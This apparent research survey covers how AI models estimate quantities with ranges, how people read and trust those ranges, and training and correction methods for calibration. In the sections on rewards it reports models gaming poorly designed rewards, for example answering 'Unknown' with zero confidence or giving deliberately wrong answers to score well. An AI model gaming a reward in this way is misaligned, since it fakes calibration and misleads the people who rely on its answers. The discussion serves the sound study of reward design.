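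A base rate is the rate at which something happened in similar cases. The organiser's base rate is last year's consumption per registrant, which scales up to 525 cups. The estimate from the three factors was 360. The geometric mean of the two is about 435, though the records probably deserve more weight than the guesses.

The experiment supports the training as a whole, but Chang and colleagues left the question of which parts helped to future research. Other habits have weaker support. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports that accurate forecasters spent longer on questions and updated their forecasts more often, but people who are good at forecasting may simply enjoy spending time on it.

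Averaging forecasts has some independent support, provided the forecasts are good. In the spring tournament, the best AI system alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. A difference that small could be chance. Adding weak systems clearly hurt. In summer, the average of all 274 systems scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. The Good Judgment Project won its tournament partly by giving more weight to people with better records. It also moved the combined probabilities further from 50%.

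The evidence for decomposition is weakest here. Cassi's system splits each question into smaller ones before searching, but it also combines several models, so its ranking isn't evidence for either step alone. *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, a survey of people who built systems for the spring tournament, compared 33 features across about 42 systems. That is too few systems to settle which habits work, though the results can suggest ideas for experiments. The main evidence for splitting an everyday quantity into parts still comes from the older estimation experiments.

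### From tournaments to everyday questions

Tournament questions are unusually well defined and carefully chosen. Those in the Good Judgment Project's tournament mostly concerned events between a month and a year away, and according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would be between 10% and 90%. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* notes that most published forecasts describe events imprecisely and use vague words for certainty. Questions to an assistant are usually imprecise too, so it will sometimes be wrong because it answered a different question from the one the user meant. It can reduce that risk by stating how it interpreted the question, as GPT-5.1 did for Montreal.

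Forecasters in a tournament see their scores, but an assistant that estimates how much coffee people will drink rarely learns how much they drank. A single total would teach it little anyway. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) calls a single outcome a noisy target for training. An assistant's skill on everyday questions therefore depends on whether its earlier training carries over to them, which tournaments don't test.

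Existing facts should be easier to estimate than future ones in one respect, because the answer is already fixed. Friedman and colleagues expected people's probabilities to support at least as much precision for the present and the past as for the future, but had no data to check this. The available results for models' ranges suggest the opposite. Claude Opus 4.5's 90% ranges for future quantities contained the true value 65% to 73% of the time, while its 95% ranges for the obscure statistics of Hobor and colleagues contained it only about 43% of the time. News reports often include a recent value from which to start a forecast, but nobody had published a comparable value for those statistics.

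How much wider the coffee range of 230 to 550 cups should be depends on the kind of question. If the assistant is as overconfident as Gemini 3.1 Pro was on future quantities, and its errors are roughly normal on the log scale, a calibrated 90% range would be about 200 to 640. If it is as overconfident as Opus 4.5 was on obscure statistics, the range would be about 80 to 1,600. The organiser's question is more like the future quantities if last year's records are available, and otherwise closer to the obscure statistics.

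## How people read and use ranges

A range of 80 to 1,600 cups may be honest, but it helps the organiser only if she reads it correctly and places a better order because of it. Researchers have measured whether people like ranges, trust them, understand them and make better decisions with them. The results differ across these four questions, so a result on one is weak evidence about the others.

### Whether people like ranges

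*Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) describes three studies in which people ranked estimates of the same quantity. One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. People saw two estimates, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300, and learned that the correct number was 159. A follow-up, *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), reports that 90% preferred the narrow range, although only the wide one contained the correct number.

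Yaniv and Foster explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure inaccuracy by comparing the error with the width of the range:

normalised error = |t − m| / g

The normalised error of a range is |t − m|/g, where t is the true value, m is the midpoint of the range and g is its width. A narrower range is more informative but has a larger normalised error for the same miss. If the true value is 159, the range 140 to 150 has a normalised error of 14/10 = 1.4, compared with 16/250 = 0.06 for the range 50 to 300. For most people, the extra information evidently made up for the worse accuracy. This has limits, because the normalised error grows quickly as a range shrinks. The estimates "120 to 140" and "130 to 132" miss 159 by similar amounts, but their normalised errors are about 1.5 and 14.

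The preference for the narrow range is more reasonable than it sounds. If both were 90% ranges, the narrow one would have the better interval score, at 10 + 20 × 9 = 190 against 250 for the wide one (lower is better). At the 95% level, the wide range would score better, at 250 against 370. The people in the study also knew the answer, so they could see that the narrow range had missed by only nine countries. The organiser can't know how far off a range will be before the conference. As Yaniv and Foster point out, people can reward an informative forecast as soon as they hear it, but an accurate one only after they learn the outcome. Ratings given before raters know the outcome therefore favour narrow ranges, which matters when developers train models on human ratings.

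*Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe* notes that studies disagree on whether people prefer a single figure to a range, which is a separate question from whether they prefer a narrow range to a very wide one. The largest set of experiments, reported in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018), found no general dislike of ranges. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants forecast an uncertain event with the help of advice, then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They rated confident advisers above those who were "not sure", but did not mark advisers down for giving a range or a numerical probability, or for calling one event "more likely" than another.

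Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, a summary of the same research, adds that when people had to choose an adviser, most picked the one who included uncertainty. The exception was "probably", which people disliked when a confident adviser used it. So people seem to accept uncertainty about an event but think less of an adviser who sounds unsure.

How people judge an adviser's confidence also depends on the person and the subject. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. The effect disappeared when the situation was highly certain.

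### Trust in the number and in its source

Officials and scientists often worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows average ratings on seven-point scales.

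| What people read | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and verbal caveat | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across the four online experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the verbal caveat lowered it by 0.55. The range hardly changed trust in the source (−0.03), and the caveat lowered it slightly (−0.21). One experiment used statistics on migration, a topic that divides British opinion. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but they reacted to the range the same way as everyone else. On the BBC website, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% had no significant effect on trust in the number or in the statisticians.

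*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same in 12 countries. In early 2020, 10,519 people read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care for COVID-19. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.26. Only the caveat significantly lowered trust in the source. A second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, compared responses to a figure for current deaths and a forecast for the following week. The range did not significantly reduce trust in either figure, but the caveat reduced trust in both.

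A small loss of trust in the number is reasonable, because readers who had thought it exact should now rely on it a little less. The caveat is worse because it reduces trust more, and readers still can't tell from it whether the number might be off by 1% or by half.

Some people react strongly to ranges, which these averages don't show. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies of environmental risks in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In small focus groups about breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused women in the less educated groups and lowered their trust, while women in the more educated groups generally wanted patients to see it.

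### What readers take a range to mean

Readers can trust a number without noticing that it is uncertain. In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, people who read "an estimated 116,000" or "around 101,000" considered the number no more uncertain than people who saw the number alone. Many readers will therefore take an assistant's reply of "about 360 cups" as a plain answer.

In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues also found that halving or doubling the range around the unemployment figure did not significantly change how uncertain people rated the figure. But the original range was only about 5% either side of the figure, and the doubled one about 10%. Readers might react more to a range like 230 to 550 cups, whose upper end is more than twice its lower end.

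In a less encouraging UK study by Kerr and colleagues, people who saw a forecast of 591 deaths a day with a range of 371 to 1,081 rated the number no more uncertain than people who saw it without the range (3.94 against 3.99). Ranges may preserve trust partly because some readers barely take them in.

People may also understand a range differently than statisticians do. Yaniv and Foster (1997) tested three ways of asking for estimates, with 43 or 44 people answering the same 42 questions for each.

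| What people had to give | Share of ranges that contained the true value |
|---|---|
| An interval they would give a friend, chosen from preset widths | 55% |
| A 95% range | 43% |
| A best guess with a "plus or minus" | 45% |

Asking people for 95% confidence did not make their ranges significantly wider, and the median person would have had to widen theirs 17-fold to include the true value 95% of the time. But a range's width was a good guide to the size of the error. When people chose from the preset widths, the true value was within one and a half widths of the midpoint about 80% of the time. For example, someone who dated an event to the 1920s might be wrong by a decade or two, but rarely by a century.

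Yaniv and Foster conclude that people use a range to signal roughly how large their error might be, without promising that the range contains the true value. A reader who applies this convention to "230 to 550 cups" would not be surprised by a total of 600, so the assistant has to say if it means a 90% range.

A range by itself also doesn't show which values inside it are most likely. Van der Bles and colleagues cite research in which people relied on their prior beliefs about climate change or gun laws to judge this. Adding a central value removes much of the ambiguity.

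Giving a central number with the range may also help with trust, though the evidence is thin. In the third experiment, 1,200 people read about a fall in unemployment in one of eight formats. "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" left trust in the number almost unchanged, while "between 17,000 and 215,000" lowered it by about half a point. The difference between the two formats is about 0.4 points, slightly less than the margin of error for such comparisons, so it could be chance. "116,000 (±99,000)" also lowered trust by about half a point, even though it gives the same centre and bounds. In the migration experiment, the plus-or-minus format did not significantly lower trust.

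### Whether people follow advice that includes a range

People's choices when money is at stake are more informative than their ratings of trust, since no money depends on the ratings. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 studies with 17,615 people, who earned more for accurate predictions. Participants first made their own forecasts, for example of the points in a football game. They then saw an adviser's best guess, with or without a range, and in most studies chose which of the two forecasts to submit. The table shows how often they chose the adviser's forecast in four of the studies.

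| What people predicted | Participants | Best guess only | Best guess and range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points scored by a basketball team | 377 | 18.7% | 25.0% (90% range) |
| Hits in a baseball game | 1,076 | 50.6% | 49.6% (90% range) |
| Points in an American football game | 3,842 | 30.4% | 33.1% (75% range) |
| Other people's survey answers | 1,959 | 34.8% | 40.6% (75% range), 40.8% (95% range) |

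The baseball study in the table was the only one of the 12 in which people followed the advice less when it included a range, and that difference was not significant. In the sports studies, ranges typically increased the share of people who followed the advice by about three percentage points. In another study, 3,622 people predicted the number of COVID-19 deaths and could revise their answer after seeing the advice. They moved 48% of the way towards a best guess alone and 52% of the way towards one with a range.

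Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people may use the range to test their own estimate. An organiser who had planned on 800 cups might dismiss an estimate of 360 as just another opinion, but from a range of 230 to 550 she would see that 800 is improbable.

Following the advice more often was usually wise, because the adviser's forecasts were on average more accurate than the participants' own in every test with good advice. But people chose their own forecasts most of the time, so a range overcame only a small part of their reluctance to follow the advice.

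But ranges also make bad advice more persuasive. In one baseball study, the adviser's predictions were random, and adding a range increased the share of people who followed them from 31.1% to 35.4%. In another study, people followed good predictions more than random ones, but the effect of adding a range did not differ significantly between the two. When several leading models gave 90% ranges for future quantities, the ranges contained the true value only 75% of the time. Readers are unlikely to notice this kind of error, because people in the survey study followed 75% and 95% ranges equally often.

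### Whether people decide better

The clearest evidence that showing people numerical uncertainty improves their decisions comes from weather forecasts. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) gave people a virtual budget and had them decide whether to pay for salting the roads before a cold night. If they didn't salt and the roads froze, they lost money. According to *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, a later series of experiments modelled on this one, people who saw the probability of freezing made more accurate decisions and trusted the forecast more than people who saw only the expected low temperature.

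*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) extended this work to other weather and climate decisions. People without expert training consistently made better decisions when forecasts included uncertainty, although the best way to express it varied with the situation. LeClerc also cites evidence that people already treat a single-value forecast as uncertain. Without a range, they therefore have to guess how large the uncertainty is.

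In the road-salting experiment, the useful number was the probability of crossing a threshold that mattered for the decision. A range of −3 to 4 degrees for the low temperature would have left people to work out that probability themselves. Similarly, the organiser would have to calculate from "230 to 550 cups" how likely 430 cups are to be enough. If the assistant knows she is considering 430, it can tell her that the probability is about 75%.

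The same experiment suggests why Kerr and colleagues never saw ranges increase trust. Their participants read one statistic and had nothing to decide, whereas the road managers needed the probability to do their job. Differences in format could also explain it, and these studies did not test the two explanations against each other.

### Uncertainty in AI answers

In ten of Gaertig and Simmons's 12 studies, the adviser was a statistical model, so the results may carry over to AI assistants. Experiments with language models have mostly tested ways of showing uncertainty other than ranges. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone saw the same answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong, and could follow links or search the web before deciding. Each of four groups saw the model's uncertainty displayed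 differently.

| Display | Agreed with the model | Final answers correct | Confidence in own answers (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| A score for each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| A score for each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed how many questions people got right. Scores for each word made people agree with the model more, and the increase was about as large for its wrong answers (from 52% to 57%) as for its right ones (from 83% to 89%). Ranges had a similar effect on random sports advice. The researchers suggest the scores did not help because the model was often confident when it was wrong.

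Showing people a score for each reasoning step reduced web searches from 34% of questions to 25%. People who saw these scores searched on 34% of the questions the model got wrong and only 16% of those it got right. In the group without scores, searching did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. So people mostly skipped searches they didn't need, which suggests their reliance on the model was mostly well placed. They also clicked fewer links, although the paper's figures for link clicks are inconsistent.

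The displays differed in form as well as level of detail. One was a bar, another a diagram of linked arguments, and the third coloured the words. The experiment therefore shows that presentation affects checking, but it can't show that the level of detail was the cause.

Villavicencio and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which answers beginning "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on a model when it was wrong. The impersonal wording "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

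*"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) reports that people find confident statements less credible in the first person. Gaertig and Simmons found in 2018 that people think less of advisers who say they are "not sure", so readers may dislike the phrase that best protects them from a wrong answer.

People also need to know what to do about uncertainty once they notice it. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that marks the doubtful parts of a long answer, explains each doubt and suggests a response. In a test, 18 people checked answers more efficiently and with less effort when they used the tool than when they saw only confidence cues. In earlier interviews, 12 people described what made them doubt a text, which was often highly specific details but also vague passages.

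Neither of these 2026 experiments used numerical ranges or included a refusal, so they can't show whether a chatbot's range helps people more than a single figure or an "I don't know". A direct test would give people the same question, such as how much coffee to order, with one of the three replies chosen at random. It would compare the cost of their orders and record how many people looked for better information before ordering.

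### Wording the estimate

The experiments on trust support giving the organiser a central value with a range for the coffee. The table applies their results to four possible replies.

| Reply | Effect of similar wording |
|---|---|
| "Around 360 cups" | Readers did not notice the uncertainty |
| "360 cups, but it could be somewhat higher or lower" | Trust in the number fell by 0.3 to 1 point out of seven |
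| "Between 230 and 550 cups" | Trust fell by about half a point in one experiment |
| "360 cups (range 230 to 550)" | Trust fell by 0.2 points or less |

The reason to state a range's confidence level is that people need it to check calibration. Readers responded the same way to 75% and 95%, so these results are not a reason to include it.

No experiment here isolates the effect of stating an assumption, but the results of Mei and colleagues suggest that people handle doubt better when they can see where it comes from and what to do about it. The assistant should name only the most important assumption, the number of cups per coffee drinker, because a full list would bury it: "I expect 360 cups, with a 90% chance that the number falls between 230 and 550. This depends mostly on my guess of two cups per coffee drinker, so it would help to check how often the venue will serve coffee."

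## Training assistants to estimate

Developers can prompt a model to word its replies like that, but prompting won't make its ranges wide enough. They can fix the width by training the model with a different reward or by correcting its ranges afterwards.

### What ordinary rewards teach

In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions, a grader gives each answer a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For questions with known answers, the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose people at the conference drink 420 cups and the grader accepts any number within 10% of that. The reply "400" scores 1, while "360" and "360, with a 90% range of 230 to 550" both score 0, even though the range contains the total. This reward gives no credit for adding a range, and adding one may lose the point if the grader expects a single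 number.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured how this reward affects a model's stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs to create uncertainty. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. But on six other sets of questions, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy, rose from 40 to 46 percentage points.

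Rewards based on human ratings have a similar problem. Developers usually train a second model to predict which answers people will like, then use its predictions as the reward. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) cites Leng and colleagues, who found that such models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence. People also rate narrow ranges more highly, so training on their ratings could teach an assistant to narrow its own.

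### Rewarding stated confidence

Damani and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and its confidence q, from 0 to 1, and the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the answer has probability p of being right, the model gets the highest expected reward by stating q = p, and that expected reward is p². A model choosing between an answer that is 60% likely to be right and one that is 30% likely can expect 0.36 from the first and 0.09 from the second. It should therefore give the first answer and say that it is 60% sure.

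This works because the penalty for poor calibration never exceeds the point for a correct answer. A logarithmic penalty has no such limit. If the reward were c plus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, an honest answer with 60% confidence would have an expected reward of

0.6 + 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.07

The model could instead get 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence. This has a higher expected reward than giving its best answer whenever that answer is less than about 65% likely to be right.

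Limiting the penalty isn't enough by itself. If the squared error in the RLCR formula counted double, the expected reward for an honest answer would be p(2p − 1), which is negative below 50%. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested such rewards on Qwen2.5-3B in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Compared with rewarding only correct answers, the doubled penalty lowered accuracy from 63% to 53% on the easy paragraph questions and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. The model had apparently learned to give up on questions it was likely to miss. With only the squared or logarithmic penalty, and no point for a correct answer, accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset. Some replies were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which the grader counted as wrong answers with perfect calibration.

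Tan and colleagues also proved that rewards that avoid this problem are closely related to the confidence thresholds of Kalai's group. The RLCR reward equals a model's average score on a test with a random, hidden threshold t, if the model answers only when its stated confidence is above t. Low thresholds are more likely than high ones. The density of t is 2(1 − t), so t is below 50% three quarters of the time. A developer who cares more about confident errors could give high thresholds more weight, and the reward would still favour honesty.

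The table shows how RLCR compared with the ordinary reward.

| Training | Accuracy, paragraph questions | Calibration error, paragraph questions | Accuracy, six other sets | Calibration error, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on the kind of question used in training, with almost no loss of accuracy. On other questions, it halved the untrained model's error, but the remaining gap between confidence and accuracy, an average of 21 percentage points, is still large. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

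In RLCR, the model analyses its own uncertainty before stating its confidence, so some of the improvement could come from the analysis. When Damani and colleagues asked the model rewarded only for correct answers to write the same analysis, its calibration error on the paragraph questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

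Bani-Harouni and colleagues used the logarithmic reward that allows deliberate errors, but prevented those errors by having training treat the model's answer as fixed once written. Only the confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10, affects the reward. The researchers also kept the confidence slightly away from 0 and 1 in the formula, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. On trivia questions, the calibration error of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters fell from 0.35 to 0.02, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. On medical exam questions, which were not part of the training, the error fell from 0.45 to 0.11. Calibration didn't improve on common-sense questions.

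A developer who wants to improve both answers and confidence can use RLCR. Rewarding Doubt can improve only the confidence, but it can safely use a penalty that would encourage deliberate errors if the answers were trained too.

Both methods score the confidence in one answer, which doesn't give a range of likely values. A model could learn to say "360 cups, and I'm 30% sure that this is within 10%", and the organiser still wouldn't know whether to prepare for 500 cups or 5,000. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR to several answers, such as three possible diagnoses, with a confidence for each. An assistant could use this format to give probabilities for 200 to 300 cups, 300 to 400 cups and so on. But the reward treats each answer as either right or wrong, so a model that put all its confidence in the interval next to the correct one would score no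 better than a model that chose an interval ten times too high.

### Rewards for numbers

Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026), in *From Critic to Confidence*, trained models to estimate the carbohydrates in a meal from a description, which people with diabetes need to know to choose an insulin dose. Their method, CARE-PPO, bases the reward on the size of the error. One version simply subtracts the error in grams. The other uses a bell curve:

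reward = 8 × exp(−error² / (2 × 10²))

An error of 7.5 grams earns about 75% of the maximum, and an error of 30 grams earns about 1%.

The method trains two models together. The actor writes the estimates, and the critic learns to predict the reward each one will get. Developers often use a critic to make reinforcement learning more stable, then discard it after training. Dhaliwal and colleagues kept it, because a critic that predicts the reward also predicts how large the error will be.

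Training with the bell-curve reward reduced the average error of the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 from 15.4 grams to 10.4. A reward that counted only answers within 7.5 grams as correct reduced it to 12.4. Training the model to imitate worked examples reduced it the most, to 9.5, but gave much less reliable signals of which estimates to trust. The critic ranked estimates by reliability better than the models' stated confidence or word probabilities did, including on meals described in other languages.

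Users never see the critic's score, but a developer could turn it into a range. With the simpler reward, the critic predicts the average error directly. If errors are roughly normal, a 90% range extends about 2.06 times the average error on each side of the estimate. For the coffee estimate of 360 cups, the average error is about 78 cups, so the range would be about 200 to 520. That is close to the range of 230 to 550 calculated from the factors, though the experiments did not test ranges made this way.

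Training on numbers can also teach a model to estimate when it shouldn't. Dhaliwal and colleagues gave the trained models 500 instructions that had nothing to do with food and counted how often they answered about carbohydrates anyway. After imitation training, the smaller model did so 73% of the time, up from 33% before training. The figure was 8% with the bell-curve reward and 29% with the simpler reward. The researchers suspect this is because the simpler reward deducted 500 points for a reply without a number, while the bell-curve reward gave it zero. A developer who wants an assistant to abstain from some questions should therefore include such questions in training and avoid penalising every reply that lacks a number.

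#### Rewarding a whole distribution

Rewarding each estimate for being close to the truth also makes a model's repeated answers to the same question more alike, because any answer that differs from its best guess is likely to lose points. The spread of those answers then no longer shows how uncertain the model is.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, avoid this by scoring a set of answers together. For K answers p₁ to p_K and a true value y, the reward is

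−(average distance between each answer and y) + ½ × (average distance between pairs of answers)

where the second average includes each answer paired with itself. This is the negative of the continuous ranked probability score, applied to a set of answers. The first term favours answers near the truth, and the second stops them from all becoming the same. Each answer then gets credit for how much the reward would fall without it.

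Suppose people drink 420 cups and a model's three answers are 300, 360 and 600. A reward based on squared error ranks 600 last because it is the furthest off. Under the new reward, 600 and 360 each get about 22 in credit, and 300 gets about 7. The answer of 600 gets as much credit as 360 because it is the only one above 420, while 300 adds little to what 360 already covers.

Park and colleagues trained models with this reward to predict the speed and memory use of programs and the properties of molecules. They rescaled the spread of every method's answers in the same way, then checked how often each method's 90% ranges contained the true value. On average, this share differed from 90% by 3 percentage points with the new reward, 15 after imitation training and 42 with squared error. The new reward also made the central estimates more accurate.

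The trained model still gives one number at a time. Park and colleagues drew 32 answers to each question to see how much they varied, but doing that for every chat reply would be slow and expensive. A developer could instead calculate a range from those answers and train the assistant to write it directly. Other researchers similarly merged repeated answers to train models to give less precise ones.

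Two other methods use the probabilities a model assigns to different values, so they don't need repeated answers. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) picks a few thresholds at random and compares the model's probabilities with the truth. If the total is 420 cups, for example, the probability of "at most 400" should be near 0 and that of "at most 500" near 1. The average over many random thresholds gives the continuous ranked probability score. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) asks a model to state probabilities for eight ordered levels of improvement in a program's speed. A model loses 1/7 of a point if it is certain of a level next to the right one, and 4/7 if it is certain of a level four away. The same scoring would suit the coffee intervals because it takes their order into account.

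### Learning from a single outcome

Training an assistant to forecast doesn't require human labels, because its forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. But one outcome is weak evidence about a probability. If a team with a 70% chance of winning loses, a reward based on that result will be higher for a forecast of 10% than for the correct forecast of 70%.

Singh and colleagues tried to train a model to estimate a team's chance of winning during American football games. Rewarding the model according to who won failed because the results were too noisy and because the training damaged the model's written reasoning by changing it in response to luck.

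The researchers replaced each game's result with the share of past games that teams in a similar situation had won. Suppose the model's forecast is 60% and the true chance is 70%. Training on individual results pushes the forecast up 70% of the time and down 30% of the time, while training on the past win rate pushes it up every time. The best forecast is the same under both signals, but the past win rate is much steadier. To protect the model's reasoning, the researchers either had it answer without reasoning or excluded the reasoning from the training updates. A 7-billion-parameter model that answered directly then became as well calibrated as the betting market.

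Training on single outcomes sometimes works. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on questions from a prediction market. It matched or beat the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, and its calibration improved greatly. *Future-as-Label*, by Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), also reports better forecasts from a larger model trained on real events. These projects used different questions, models and training methods from the football experiment, so it is unclear why they succeeded.

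For the coffee question, records from many conferences would be the equivalent of the win rate. A developer could compare the assistant's range with the spread of totals at similar events, rather than with the total from one event. The choice of similar events matters, because grouping all conferences of 300 people together would train the assistant to ignore whether the venue serves coffee all day.

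### Rewarding the range itself

The most direct way to train an assistant to give good ranges would be to use the negative interval score as its reward. On the log scale, this reward would subtract ln(u/l) for the width of a 90% range from l to u. If the true value fell outside the range, it would also subtract 20 times the log distance from that value to the nearest endpoint.

The interval score is proper, so the model's honest range would earn the best average reward. The score already measures the range against the true total, so the model can't look better calibrated by deliberately giving a wrong range, and the reward needs no extra point for correctness.

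The main practical difficulty is that the penalties can be very large. A single answer in the wrong units can lose more points than a hundred honest coffee ranges, so a developer may want to cap the penalty.

Capping the penalty for a miss can ruin the incentive to give an honest range. Suppose the cap is 0.5. The reply "exactly 360 cups" has no width, so it loses at most 0.5. An honest range of 230 to 550 cups loses 0.87 for its width, even when it contains the total. A model trained this way would learn to give a plain answer.

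A higher cap helps, but how high it must be depends on how uncertain the model is. The table shows the reply with the best expected reward for each of two honest 90% ranges, assuming the uncertainty is normally distributed on the log scale. The percentages are the chances that the reply contains the true total.

| Cap on the penalty | Honest range is 230 to 550 | Honest range is 80 to 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
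| 0.5 | "360" | "360" |
| 2 | 255 to 505 (81%) | "360" |
| 5 | 235 to 550 (89%) | 130 to 990 (74%) |
| None | 230 to 550 (90%) | 80 to 1,600 (90%) |

If the penalty were capped at 2, the model would give a range when it knew a fair amount and a single figure when it knew little. A safer method is to limit the values instead of the penalty. For example, the grader could treat any bound or true total below 50 cups as 50 and any above 5,000 as 5,000. The penalty for a miss would then be at most about 92 points, and the honest range would still be the best reply.

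Wrong reference answers would have the opposite effect. Suppose 5% of them are far too high or far too low, in equal numbers, and the model can't tell which ones are wrong. To cover 90% of the reference answers, its ranges would have to contain about 95% of the true values. This would make them about 18% too wide on the log scale, which is a smaller problem than the overconfidence of current models.

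*Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) includes a weighted interval score in a reward for training models that analyse tables of data, not assistants. The reward has five other terms, including separate ones for width and coverage. Adding terms can change which range scores best. If a reward penalized width twice, for example, the best-scoring "90%" range would be an 80% range. Terms that reward coverage can offset this, but the developer has to check that they do so by the right amount.

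Imitation is simpler, but it can teach a model to give poor estimates. *BAGEN* (2026) describes training AI agents to predict how much of their token budget they would still need (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes). When the training examples had narrow ranges, set at 10% of the remaining budget, the model's ranges contained the true value 26% of the time. With a fixed width of 1,000 tokens, they contained it more than 90% of the time, but their midpoints were off by 170%. A fixed width of 100 tokens gave 47%, and adding reinforcement learning did not raise that much. A model can't learn from fixed-width ranges which tasks are harder to predict.

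### Rewarding what readers can predict

Because the interval score ignores the reasoning in a reply, it can't teach an assistant to state useful assumptions.

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li, Ma and Hashimoto (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to write short texts that included statements of confidence, and rewarded each text as a whole for how well it helped a reader. A second model, acting as the reader, used the text to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The reward was higher when the reader gave the correct answer a higher probability. Readers' predictions were about as accurate as those based on texts from models trained only for factual accuracy, and they were better calibrated.

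This work is from an earlier generation of models, but the method suits estimates. A simulated organiser could read the assistant's reply, learn that the venue serves coffee all day and then predict the total. She could adjust the figure more easily if the reply stated its assumption of two cups per drinker than if it gave only a range, so the reward would favour replies that state useful assumptions. However, real people may read replies differently from the simulated reader. A model might interpret "around 360" as a sign of uncertainty, although people in experiments did not.

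### Widening ranges after training

A developer who can't retrain a model can still correct its ranges. Conformal adjustment widens them by an amount learned from past misses, so that coverage reaches the stated level. *LLMs are Overconfident* describes these steps:

1. Collect n questions with known answers and have the model give a range for each.
2. For each question, calculate how far the true value y is outside the range: s = max(l − y, y − u). If the range contains the value, s is zero or negative.
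3. Sort the results from lowest to highest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it Q.
4. Lower the bottom of each new range by Q and raise the top by Q.

The paper applies this to powers of ten, so Q is a factor. A developer who has 99 past questions and wants 90% ranges takes the 90th result. If it is 0.1, she divides the lower bound by 10 to the power 0.1, or about 1.26, and multiplies the upper bound by the same number. The coffee range of 230 to 550 becomes about 180 to 690.

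This works because, if the new question is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, its result is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the widened range contains the true value. The model's ranges don't have to be calibrated beforehand.

In tests of three small models, the adjustment brought coverage close to the stated level. It also lowered the average interval score by 25% for 90% ranges, 28% for 95% ranges and 59% for 99% ranges. The extra width therefore added less to the score than the prevented misses would have. For GPT-4o-mini's 99% ranges, the score fell to 109, compared with 191 using the model's internal probabilities.

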